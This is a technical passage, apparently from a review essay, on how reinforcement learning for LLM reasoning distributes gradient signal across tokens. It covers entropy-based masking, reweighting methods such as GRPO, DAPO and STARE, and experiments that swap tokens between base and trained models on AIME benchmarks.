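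*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines planning tokens by their function in an argument rather than by their entropy. Planning tokens are those in "strategic grams", which are recurring phrases that guide the logical flow, such as "Let's try a different approach". All other tokens count as execution, including calculations and formatting.

Planning phrases and high-entropy tokens should overlap only partly. The first word of a phrase like "Let's try a different approach" may have high entropy, but the rest is fairly predictable after the first few words, so "approach" is a planning token with low entropy. A choice between two ways of writing the same equation can also have high entropy without being part of any plan.

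Planning phrases may not be the tokens that change the outcome, either. In the multiplication example, the choice between "30" and "35" counts as execution, but it moves the success probability from 0.95 to 0.05. A model can also generate a phrase that introduces a different approach and then repeat its previous calculation.

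## Which tokens carry the policy-gradient signal

Each token's contribution to the policy gradient is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by its advantage. The log-probability gradient depends only on the model's prediction, while the advantage depends on the reward. The log-probability gradient alone makes uncertain positions account for most of the update, but the model doesn't necessarily learn most from them.

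### The gradient at one position

At each step the model computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The log-probability of the token $a$ that the model wrote is $z_a-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi_a}{\partial z_v}=\mathbb{1}[v=a]-\pi_v.$$

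Making $a$ more likely therefore raises its score in proportion to $1-\pi_a$ and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. In the multiplication example, if the model wrote "30", which had probability 0.9, the components are +0.1 for "30" and −0.1 for "35". If it wrote "35", they are +0.9 for "35" and −0.9 for "30".

The squared length of this gradient is $1-2\pi_a+\sum_v\pi_v^2$. Averaging over the tokens that the model might write gives

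$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[1-2\pi_a+\sum_v\pi_v^2\Big]=1-\sum_v\pi_v^2=D,$$

which is the dispersion.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at every position. At 80 per cent of positions it gives one token a probability of 0.999, and at the other 20 per cent it gives each token 0.5. The dispersion is about 0.002 at the first kind of position and 0.5 at the second. Weighted by frequency, these become 0.0016 and 0.1, so the even splits account for about 98 per cent of the squared gradient. The calculation doesn't involve the reward, so the share would be the same if the checker marked answers right or wrong by tossing a coin. Uncertain tokens therefore carry most of the gradient largely because of how the softmax function works.

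Training changes the model's parameters, which affect the scores through many layers. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, under mild assumptions, the size of the gradient at any layer's output lies between two multiples of $1-\pi_a$. These bounds could be far apart in a deep network, but the team also measured the gradient over all parameters and found its size roughly proportional to $1-\pi_a$.

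### Size and signal

To find what the model learns on average, we multiply each token's gradient by its advantage before averaging. The weighted advantages at a position sum to zero, so most terms cancel, leaving an expected push of $\pi_vA_v$ on the score of token $v$. If two tokens have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and the first is better by a value gap of $\Delta$, its advantage is $(1-p)\Delta$ and the push on its score is

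$$p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

The other token's score gets an equal push in the opposite direction.

| Choice | Probabilities | Value gap | Squared gradient (dispersion) | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" or "thus" | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two methods, one much better | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "30" or "35" | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.081 |
| Rare but much better token | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.009 |

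The first two rows have gradients of the same size, but the model can learn nothing useful about reward from the first. Each time it writes "so" or "thus", the update still moves the scores, but these movements are noise because they are unrelated to the choice's effect on the outcome.

GRPO can't separate the two cases within one answer. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, so every token in a right answer gets an advantage of +1 and every token in a wrong one gets −1. If a right answer contains "so" and the better method, the update raises the scores of both by 0.5 and lowers the scores of their alternatives by 0.5. The difference appears only after averaging the updates over many answers.

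The number of answers required depends on the value gap $\Delta$. At an even split, the signal matches the noise after about $1/\Delta^2$ samples, which is one or two for a gap of 0.8 and 400 for a gap of 0.05. Two answers seldom share the same text beyond their opening, so this averaging has to happen across similar positions in different answers, through the model's shared parameters. Uneven splits require more samples. Li calculates that where a rare token with probability $\varepsilon$ turns failure into success, a single sample has a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the ratio is 0.1, and the signal matches the noise after about 100 samples.

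Another of Li's results limits how much signal an answer can contain. The model's own choices are the only source of randomness in the text, so the variance of the final reward equals the sum of the policy variances at each position, averaged over answers. For a problem the model solves half the time, that total is 0.25. At a two-way choice, the squared length of the expected push equals the dispersion times the policy variance. With advantages of ±1, the fraction of a position's squared update that is signal is therefore its policy variance divided by 0.25. These fractions add up to one over a whole answer, on average.

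If an answer had 2,400 uncertain positions, each a two-way choice, the fraction of signal would average at most 1/2,400, or 0.04 per cent. One position could have far more. In the second row of the table, the policy variance is 0.16, so 64 per cent of the squared update is signal. If every answer passed through that choice, it would take up 64 per cent of the total, leaving 36 per cent for all the other positions. For most uncertain positions in a long answer, the update from a single sample must therefore be almost entirely noise.

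### Entropy as a ceiling on credit

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar limit in terms of information. It defines a token's hindsight credit by comparing the token's probability before the model writes it with its probability once the result is known. In the multiplication example, "35" starts with a probability of 0.1. That probability rises to 0.095/0.14, or 0.68, if the answer turns out wrong, and falls below 0.01 if the answer is right.

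Averaged over tokens and results, the logarithm of this change is the mutual information between the token and the reward, $I$. It can't exceed the token entropy:

$$I(\text{token};\text{reward}\mid\text{text so far})\le H_t.$$

At the "30" or "35" position, the information is about 0.21 nats and the entropy is 0.33. At the "so" or "thus" position, the information is zero and the entropy is 0.69. He et al. therefore treat entropy as a capacity, which shows where credit could be but not where it is. The total capacity across an answer far exceeds what the reward can supply. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 0.69 nats about the whole answer, which equals the entropy at a single "so" or "thus" position.

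To see where training has lasting effects, one experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one of four types of token at a time, divided by whether the token's entropy was above or below average and whether the answer was right or wrong. The test was AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem. In right answers, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same accuracy, and it did 12 per cent worse on the chance that at least one of the 32 attempts succeeds. In wrong answers, training on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy tokens and reached a higher average accuracy.

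These results are consistent with the ceiling, but we would also expect slower learning from low-entropy tokens because their gradients are smaller. The loss of variety is more informative. Training on low-entropy tokens in right answers repeatedly reinforced tokens the model already favoured, which made its answers less varied. With up to 256 attempts per problem, it did worse than the untrained model because it could no longer solve some problems it had occasionally solved before.

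### Unlikely tokens dominate the update

The gradient at a position also depends on which token the model sampled. When "30" has probability 0.9 and "35" has probability 0.1, the squared gradient is 0.02 if the model samples "30" and 1.62, or 81 times as large, if it samples "35".

Yang and colleagues studied this imbalance while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. They grouped the tokens by probability and updated one group at a time. Updating only the tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of all tokens in almost the same pattern as a full update. It also changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating those tokens directly did.

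The updates often changed the probabilities of likely tokens in the wrong direction. Training should raise the probability of tokens in correct answers, but slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 0.75 became more likely. The gradient from such a token is so small that updates from tokens elsewhere in the text can easily outweigh it.

The team tried two remedies. The first gives unlikely tokens less weight by multiplying the advantage by $\alpha\pi_a+(1-\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The second updates tokens with a probability of at most 0.5 before the rest, so that the later update can correct damage from the earlier one. On the puzzles, the remedies improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results by 35.9 and 38.5 per cent over plain GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the gains were only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Reversing the order of the two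 updates made training collapse, which supports the team's explanation of the second remedy.

Clipping offsets some of the imbalance. Raising a token's score by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-\pi_a$ times that amount, where $\pi_a$ is the token's probability, so unlikely tokens reach the clipping limit sooner. A token with a probability above 0.78 cannot reach DAPO's upper limit, because a 28 per cent increase would take it past 1. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities varies much more for unlikely tokens, which are therefore more likely to be clipped. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every ratio is still 1.

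### Combining entropy and probability

These findings are in some tension with the masking experiment. Wang and colleagues kept only high-entropy tokens, which are often unlikely ones, while Yang and colleagues reduced the influence of unlikely tokens. Both reported improvements. Yang and colleagues also found that masking high-probability tokens made plain GRPO considerably worse.

Entropy at a position is the same whichever token the model writes there, so an entropy mask keeps or drops "so" and "thus" together, and their contributions to the gradient still cancel over many answers. A mask based on the written token's probability can keep one option and drop the other. Suppose the model writes "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4, and the answer is already going better than average. If training keeps only "thus", it makes "thus" more likely on average even though the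 choice doesn't matter.

Lv and colleagues propose a Relative Surprisal Index (RSI) to combine the two criteria:

$$\mathrm{RSI}_t=1+\frac{\log\pi_a}{H_t}.$$

A token's surprisal is $-\log\pi_a$, and entropy is the average surprisal at a position. The index is therefore zero when a token's surprisal equals the entropy, positive when it is lower and negative when it is higher. It can't exceed 1, and most tokens in the paper's data were close to 1. Training keeps only tokens whose index falls in an interval around zero that extends further on the negative side, which excludes predictable tokens and extremely unlikely ones.

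This filter improved on GRPO by 2 to 3 points on the AIME and AMC competitions, with 32 attempts per problem, for Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It also beat the entropy mask and Yang and colleagues' method while producing shorter answers. But the index doesn't use the reward, so it can't separate signal from noise either. When two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, both have an RSI of zero, which puts "so" and "thus" at the centre of the interval. In the multiplication, "30" has an RSI of about 0.68 and "35" about −6.1. The filter could therefore discard the mistake that decides the answer, depending on where the interval ends.

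### How training uses up entropy

Removing noisy tokens is one possible source of improvement, and keeping the model from becoming too certain too early is another. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They found that, on average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

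They fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and average entropy $\mathcal{H}$ with

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal{H}}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Accuracy would then stop at $b-a$ when the entropy reached zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on programming. The fit doesn't prove that lost entropy pays for accuracy, since both change steadily during training. Cui and colleagues note that experiments with other models or data have shown different patterns.

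They attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance, described earlier, between a token's probability and its advantage. Rewarding an unlikely, high-advantage token raises entropy, but the covariance was mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

Cui and colleagues therefore tried two ways of restricting the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov drops a small random selection of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the predictions at them. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library they used, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 45.8 per cent over the tests with plain GRPO, 47.2 with DAPO's clip-higher rule, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain over GRPO was about 2 points. The larger model benefited more, as in the masking experiment, even though these methods leave nearly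 all tokens in the update.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, calculate how one sampled token affects the entropy at its position. When an answer has advantage $\hat A$, a small step changes the entropy at a rate of $-\hat A\,\Phi(\pi_a)$, where

$$\Phi(\pi_a)=\pi_a(\log\pi_a+H)-\sum_v\pi_v^2(\log\pi_v+H).$$

This is about +0.04 for "30" and about −0.36 for "35". So rewarding "35" would increase entropy nine times as fast as rewarding "30" reduces it, but the model writes "30" nine times as often. If the choice didn't affect the result, the two effects on entropy would cancel exactly.

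Luo and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any distribution. To first order, then, entropy falls because likely tokens tend to appear in better answers, and choices between synonyms contribute nothing on average. Over many updates, random changes could still make one word more likely than others that began equally likely.

Because the opposing effects nearly cancel, a small change in weighting can reverse the trend. STARE gives extra weight to the most surprising tokens in right answers, and one version also gives less weight to the most surprising tokens in wrong ones. It does this only while the model's average entropy is below a target. STARE reports accuracies 4 to 8 per cent higher than DAPO and other methods on AIME 2024 and 2025, using models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

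For right answers, this does the opposite of Yang and colleagues' reweighting, which reduces the influence of unlikely tokens whether the answer is right or wrong. Both methods can improve on plain GRPO if unlikely tokens disturb the predictions at other positions but some of them are also the model's only examples of a good alternative. The gains therefore don't show that either group of tokens contains the real decisions.

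The positions at which training protects entropy may matter too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, penalised a small Qwen2.5 mathematics model when its entropy at uncertain positions fell below a minimum. When scored on its most common answer from several attempts, the model averaged 41.6 per cent accuracy across five tests, compared with 38.3 per cent when the minimum applied to all positions. Three of the tests are AIME papers with 30 problems each, so the difference is equivalent to about five AIME problems. The team says it doesn't claim to have identified the tokens that cause success.

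### Tighter limits on confident tokens

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* found, in the comparison described earlier, that keeping low-entropy tokens under control works better than removing them, which suggests that they contribute something useful. Its method, Archer, lets the probability of a token in the top fifth by entropy change by up to 50 per cent per round of sampling, compared with 20 per cent for the other tokens. It also applies a penalty when the model's predictions for those other tokens drift from the original model's.

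Archer ranks tokens within each answer, because a threshold for the whole batch can label as few as 4 per cent of a confident answer's tokens as uncertain. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | Entropy mask | Yang and colleagues' method | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 | 67.9 |

The entropy mask scores 3.4 and 2.0 points higher than GRPO here, a larger gain than in most of the other comparisons at this size. So the mask can help small models, at least when training starts from the finished Qwen3 models rather than the base models. But a method that reduces the influence of unlikely tokens did almost as well, and one that kept all tokens did better.

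The limits on confident tokens affected accuracy on a programming test. It was 28.7 per cent when their probabilities could change by up to 20 per cent, but 24.6 per cent with a limit of 10 per cent and 26.0 per cent with a limit of 30 per cent. Removing the penalty for drift reduced accuracy from 29.4 to 26.6 per cent, and making the penalty five times as strong reduced it to 26.2 per cent. Confident tokens thus seem to need some training, but not too much. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only uses them to carry out decisions made elsewhere, unless it also has to learn how to carry out those decisions.

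### Updating random tokens

Wang and colleagues did not test updating a random fifth of the tokens. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with Qwen3-8B in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*. They kept each token with probability 0.5 and doubled the contribution of each kept token to make up for the missing ones. Over five runs, this matched training on all tokens.

They prove that such a random sample leaves the expected gradient unchanged if every token has a nonzero probability of selection and its contribution is divided by that probability. However, sampling adds noise. Keeping a fraction $p$ of tokens multiplies the average squared gradient of each token by $1/p$, so keeping a random fifth would raise it fivefold.

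Keeping only the first half of every answer doesn't meet the condition, because later tokens never contribute. Sang and colleagues instead cut each answer at a random point and give more weight to the later tokens that survive. This also matched full training and reduced training calculation time by 29 per cent. An earlier method in *Token-Efficient RL for LLM Reasoning* (2025) always keeps the opening tokens, on the grounds that they often contain key steps, and samples some of the later ones.

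*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* made the comparison with a fifth of the tokens. In a diagnostic on 40 per cent of the training data, training on a random fifth scored 42.60 and training on all tokens scored 43.55. The scores below, including the 34.35 for the entropy mask and 34.39 for ordinary training quoted earlier, come from runs on the full training set. All use Qwen3-8B, and the last column includes the spread across repeated runs.

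| Tokens updated | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Random fifth | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
| Highest token entropy | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |
| Lowest attention entropy | 5.60 | 30.47 | 24.39 | 66.43 | 31.72 ± 0.43 |
| Highest attention entropy | 4.62 | 20.18 | 16.82 | 46.79 | 22.10 ± 10.64 |

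The random fifth came within 0.7 points of both the entropy mask and full training, and its gap to the entropy mask is no larger than the spread across runs. In the worked example of even splits and near-certain tokens, the most uncertain fifth holds about 98 per cent of the squared gradient, while a random fifth would hold about 20 per cent. If real text is at all similar, the two sets of tokens held very different shares of the gradient yet trained the model about equally well, so a set's share of the gradient is a poor guide to how much the model can learn from it.

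The random fifth also scored highest of the five on AIME, where the entropy mask scored lowest. The entropy mask led on MATH and Minerva. AIME has so few problems that the difference there may not be reliable, but it doesn't support the idea that uncertain tokens matter most on the hardest problems.

Some choices of tokens clearly fail. Updating only the first fifth of each answer taught the model almost nothing, and its answers quickly became shorter. Updating the last fifth worked better but stayed well below full training. With the least uncertain fifth, the model also stayed near zero on most measures, and its answers eventually shrank to almost nothing. The random fifth therefore works because it samples every part of the answer and every kind of token, not because any fifth will do.

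The last two rows of the table use attention entropy, which is different from token entropy. Attention entropy is low when the model's attention heads put their weight on a few earlier tokens as it writes a new one, and high when they spread it over many. It is only weakly correlated with token entropy (−0.19 over about 98,000 tokens). Training on the fifth of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable but gave somewhat worse results than training on all tokens. Training on the highest fifth collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three averaged 35.80, but that average excludes the collapsed runs, so it isn't evidence that these tokens are better.

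In direct measurements, the gradient from random tokens pointed closest to the full gradient. The gradient from tokens with low attention entropy started out well aligned but drifted away, and the gradient from tokens with high attention entropy kept changing direction. Keeping every token but varying its weight by attention entropy raised the average from 34.39 to as much as 37.40. Shifting the emphasis from low to high attention entropy during training gave 37.15, and the reverse gave 36.85, so most of that gain didn't depend on the order.

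These controls show that training on a fifth of the tokens can work without selecting uncertain ones, which removes one of the main reasons to think the selected tokens must be special. They don't settle the question about forking tokens, because they all use 8-billion-parameter models, and Wang and colleagues found their clear advantages at 14 and 32 billion, with longer answers. The missing experiment is training on a random fifth of the tokens at those sizes, repeated over several runs. The extra noise from random selection shrinks as answers get longer, so with long answers a random fifth should do about as well as full training. If the most uncertain fifth still did better by several points, the choice of tokens would have to be the reason, though that could still be because it preserves the model's variety.

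## Which token choices reinforcement learning changes

Many of the thousands of gradient updates in a training run cancel out, so comparing the finished model with the one it started from shows where training had a lasting effect. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two trained versions of it, one from DAPO and one from SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that puts tighter limits on how far training can move the model.

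Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every AIME 2024 problem. At each position in these answers, the team gave the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) the same preceding text and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(\pi_{\text{base}}+\pi_{\text{RL}}),$$

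which is zero when the predictions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. It was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions under DAPO and more than 98 per cent under SimpleRL.

Part of this sparseness comes from how the team measured divergence. Before comparing the predictions, they reduced each one to the most likely tokens that together held 70 per cent of the probability, because their sampling program did the same. If one model gave a token 0.72 and the other gave it 0.99, the divergence was therefore exactly zero. The pattern was similar without this cut.

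A small divergence can also go with a large effect. Suppose training raised the probability of "30" in the multiplication example from 0.9 to 0.99. The success probability would rise from 0.86 to 0.94, but the divergence would be only about 0.02, even without the cut.

The changes were largest on average at the start of an answer, smaller in the middle, and slightly larger again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Whether a position changes depends on more than the word that appears there. "The" was among the most common tokens at positions with high divergence between the models before and after reinforcement learning, but the two models nearly agreed at most of its appearances.

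Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed Qwen2.5-32B at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and throughout the text, so not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes. With equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps, supervised fine-tuning also moved the parameters 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning in the 32B model and 7 times as far in a 7B model.

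The imitation data for the 32B model were 42,000 answers from a collection distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the model had to adopt another model's way of writing. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own answers, in which most tokens already have a high probability and so produce small gradients. The sparseness of its changes could come from this and not from the reward. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers would help to separate the two explanations.

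### Confident and uncertain positions

Mostly the same positions remain the most uncertain throughout training, but Meng and colleagues found that the changes only partly coincide with them. The positions that hardly changed were mostly ones where the base model was confident, though some were uncertain. The positions that did change were mostly uncertain ones under SimpleRL, but under DAPO they also included many where the base model had been confident.

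The two 32B models differ in more than their limits on change, so the team trained a 7B model twice with DAPO, once with the usual clip-higher limit of 28 per cent and once with 20 per cent. Training with the looser limit changed more positions, and more of them were positions where the base model had been confident.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a much closer link between the model's uncertainty at a position and how much reinforcement learning changes the token's probability there. Verma had Qwen3-14B write the first 64 tokens of its answer to each of 32 mathematics problems, always choosing the most likely token, and compared each token's log-probability before and after reinforcement learning. Of the 2,048 positions, the tenth with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3 per cent of the total change, and the half with the highest entropy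 for 99.8 per cent. The rank correlation between entropy and the size of the change was 0.95.

Much of this correlation would appear even if training had shifted token scores by the same amount at every position, because the same small increase in a token's score changes its log-probability 500 times as much at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.999. The concentration of change at uncertain positions describes how the model's behaviour changed, but it doesn't show that the training signal was aimed at forks.

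Verma's result agrees with the SimpleRL finding but seems to conflict with the DAPO finding. His measure could have detected cases where training reversed a confident prediction, because when a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.10, its log-probability changes by 2.3 nats. Since the more confident half of his positions contributed only 0.2 per cent of the total, such reversals must have been almost absent from his sample.

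The strength of the training may explain the difference. Verma's trained model gained 2.1 percentage points on 30 problems with one attempt each, while DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8 to 45 per cent. The choice of text may also matter, because Verma looked at short openings written by the base model, whereas Meng and colleagues used full answers written by the trained one. Once the trained model's answer departs from what the base model would have written, the base model may assign a high probability to a different next token.

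A change concentrated at uncertain tokens doesn't necessarily improve the model. When Verma tested the same trained model on AIME with its long-reasoning mode on, it averaged 22 per cent, down from 46 per cent before training.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions account for the gain in accuracy by having the two models write answers together. In the forward experiment, both models predict the next token from the same text. The base model supplies the token if the divergence between their predictions is below a threshold, and the trained model supplies it if the divergence is above. The token is added to the shared text, and the process repeats.

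After a set number of swaps, the base model finishes the answer alone and the team checks the result. They then remove that ending and continue swapping, which gives an accuracy for each number of swaps. In the reverse experiment, the trained model writes most of the text and the base model supplies the tokens where the two differ.

The table gives the number of swaps needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy. It leaves out swaps where both models would have written the same token.

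| Test | Training | Tokens inserted | Swaps per answer | Share of tokens (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained into base | 38 | 3.9 | 8.2 | over 25 |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base into trained | 29 | 5.0 | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained into base | 280 | 7.8 | 8.2 | over 44 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base into trained | 173 | 10.1 | 44.8 | under 8.5 |
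| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained into base | 13 | 1.5 | 5.3 | over 14 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base into trained | 31 | 4.7 | 12.7 | under 4 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained into base | 230 | 6.5 | 5.0 | over 33 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base into trained | 181 | 9.9 | 32.0 | under 4.5 |

On AIME 2024, DAPO, the stronger training method, needed about seven times as many token swaps as SimpleRL for about twice the gain. This is partly because its answers were longer, at about 3,600 tokens compared with 1,000 for SimpleRL, based on the counts and shares of swapped tokens. The share of tokens swapped was only twice as high.

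It is unsurprising that accuracy recovers at some threshold, because with a threshold of zero the trained model would supply every token on which the two models differ, and the mixture would write exactly as the trained model does. Meng and colleagues prove a related limit for a rule that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under that rule, the divergence between the mixture's whole answers and the trained model's is at most the threshold times the average number of unswapped positions. With a threshold of 0.08 and 3,000 unswapped positions, that limit is 240 nats, which is too loose to guarantee anything about accuracy. Since neither result implies that a few swaps would be enough to recover the accuracy, the low number of swaps is a real finding.

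Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They had both models always choose their most likely token, and replaced the base model's choice with the trained model's wherever the two differed. They report that the choices differed at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and that the replacements reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. The matching accuracy was guaranteed, because the resulting text is what the trained model would have generated on its own.

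### Gradual gains

In Meng and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steadily as they swapped more of the trained model's tokens into the base model's text, beginning with the first few swaps. On AIME 2024, each swap added an average of about 0.4 percentage points for SimpleRL and 0.1 for DAPO. In the reverse experiment, accuracy fell at a similarly steady pace. Meng and colleagues conclude that the gains build up over many decision points.

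The smooth curves rule out a turning point that comes at the same stage in every answer, but each answer could still have one or two turning points at different stages, because each point on a curve averages 32 answers to each of 30 problems. If every answer had exactly one decisive swap, equally likely to be any of 38, average accuracy would rise in a straight line even though the other 37 swaps in each answer did nothing. Distinguishing this case from many small gains would require the success probability before and after each swap in individual answers.

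As a control, the team inserted tokens from the trained model at random positions, which raised accuracy much more slowly. But the two models agree at most positions, so most random swaps could not have had much effect.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used better controls. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each. Their rule for switching between the models has no threshold. When the models' first choices for the next token differ, the program uses the trained model's first choice. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

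| Text written by | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2 |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

Taking about 4 per cent of the tokens from the trained model, or roughly 250 per answer, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training (95 per cent interval 77 to 109). With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. The mixture leaves out any training effect that made the model's most likely choice even more likely, so those effects may mainly reduce variety.

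The opening word "Alright" accounts for about a third of the gain. The trained model usually begins with "Alright, I have this problem", so every mixed answer begins with "Alright". The exact share is uncertain, because forcing the opening "Alright, I" gave a score of only 11.6 per cent, and the base model's score varied from 8.2 to 10.3 between runs. Some of the benefit may also have little to do with mathematics. In 43 per cent of the mixed answers, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which the base model would have written to continue the chat format instead of starting its answer.

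After the same opening, the later swaps added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own first choice at the disputed positions added 1.5 of these, which is the gain from not sampling an unlucky token (third row of the table). Using the trained model's choice added the remaining 3.7, so it does matter which token the model writes there.

The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost double the base model's 3,248. The borrowed tokens had shifted the base model to a longer style of answer, although it still wrote 96 per cent of the text. Some of the 250 swaps may therefore be repeated pushes towards that style rather than separate decisions.

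### Mostly ordinary words

Most of the swapped tokens don't look like decisions. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct mixed answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. These answers contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text. Three quarters were ordinary rewordings, such as "maybe" for "perhaps", and only 2.6 per cent were openings, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re".

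Meng and colleagues also found that most of the swapped tokens would seem plausible to a reader, and often interchangeable. They take this to suggest that the model's reasoning is sensitive to differences in wording that a person would ignore. It may also be that most of the swaps have no effect and a few matter a lot. Both teams insert the tokens as a group, so their accuracy figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

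In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the important swap seems easy to identify. The problem is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The equation splits into two cases, with 51 and 67 solutions, and the mixture of base and trained models first adds these to get 118. The next token is "Wait", the trained model's first choice, instead of the base model's, which would have started a new section. The mixture then checks whether the cases overlap, with the base model still writing most of the text, finds (0, 0) in both, and corrects the total to 117. The base model failed this problem in all 16 attempts, while the mixture solved it in 10.

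However, the trained model supplied 84 tokens in that answer, and the team didn't test "Wait" alone. In another of their examples, "Wait" introduces a justified doubt about where the diagonals of a rhombus lie, but the answer still relies on the faulty assumption and is wrong.

After reinforcement learning, the model's first choice was usually a token that was already likely under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, Meng and colleagues found that the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 per cent under SimpleRL. At about 30 per cent of these positions, both models had the same first choice, so training had changed only the probabilities. Under DAPO, only about 5 per cent of the new first choices had a probability below 0.01 in the base model.

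Akgül and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models. Where the base and trained models' top choices differed, the trained model's choice had an average rank of 2.1 to 2.4 in the base model's list, where the minimum possible was 2. This fits how training works, since a model can only be rewarded for tokens it samples. Rare promotions of low-ranked tokens could still be important, since the better token at an exploration fork starts out improbable.

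If the changing positions produce the gain, giving them more weight during training should help. Meng and colleagues tried this with DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weighting each token by how far the latest updates had moved its probability. Over three runs, average accuracy on three competition tests was 42.5 per cent with ordinary training, 45.1 with more weight on the tokens changing most, and 44.9 with more weight on those changing least. Since opposite weightings gave almost the same improvement, the experiment doesn't support concentrating on the tokens that change.

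### Where to change a token and what to write

The swap rules need the trained model's prediction at every position, both to decide where to intervene and to supply the new token. Zhang and colleagues' trained model had already learned from about 470,000 sampled answers before they used it this way. Their experiment shows that a small number of changes is enough once they are known. A model at the start of training doesn't have that information, so the number of swaps doesn't measure how hard the changes were to learn.

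Finding the positions is the easier part, because the base model's uncertainty identifies most of them. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared four rules for deciding when to replace a base model's token with a trained model's, using three pairs of models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. One rule replaced tokens at random, one used the base model's entropy, and one used the divergence between the two models. The fourth replaced the token that the base model had just sampled if training had made that token sufficiently less likely.

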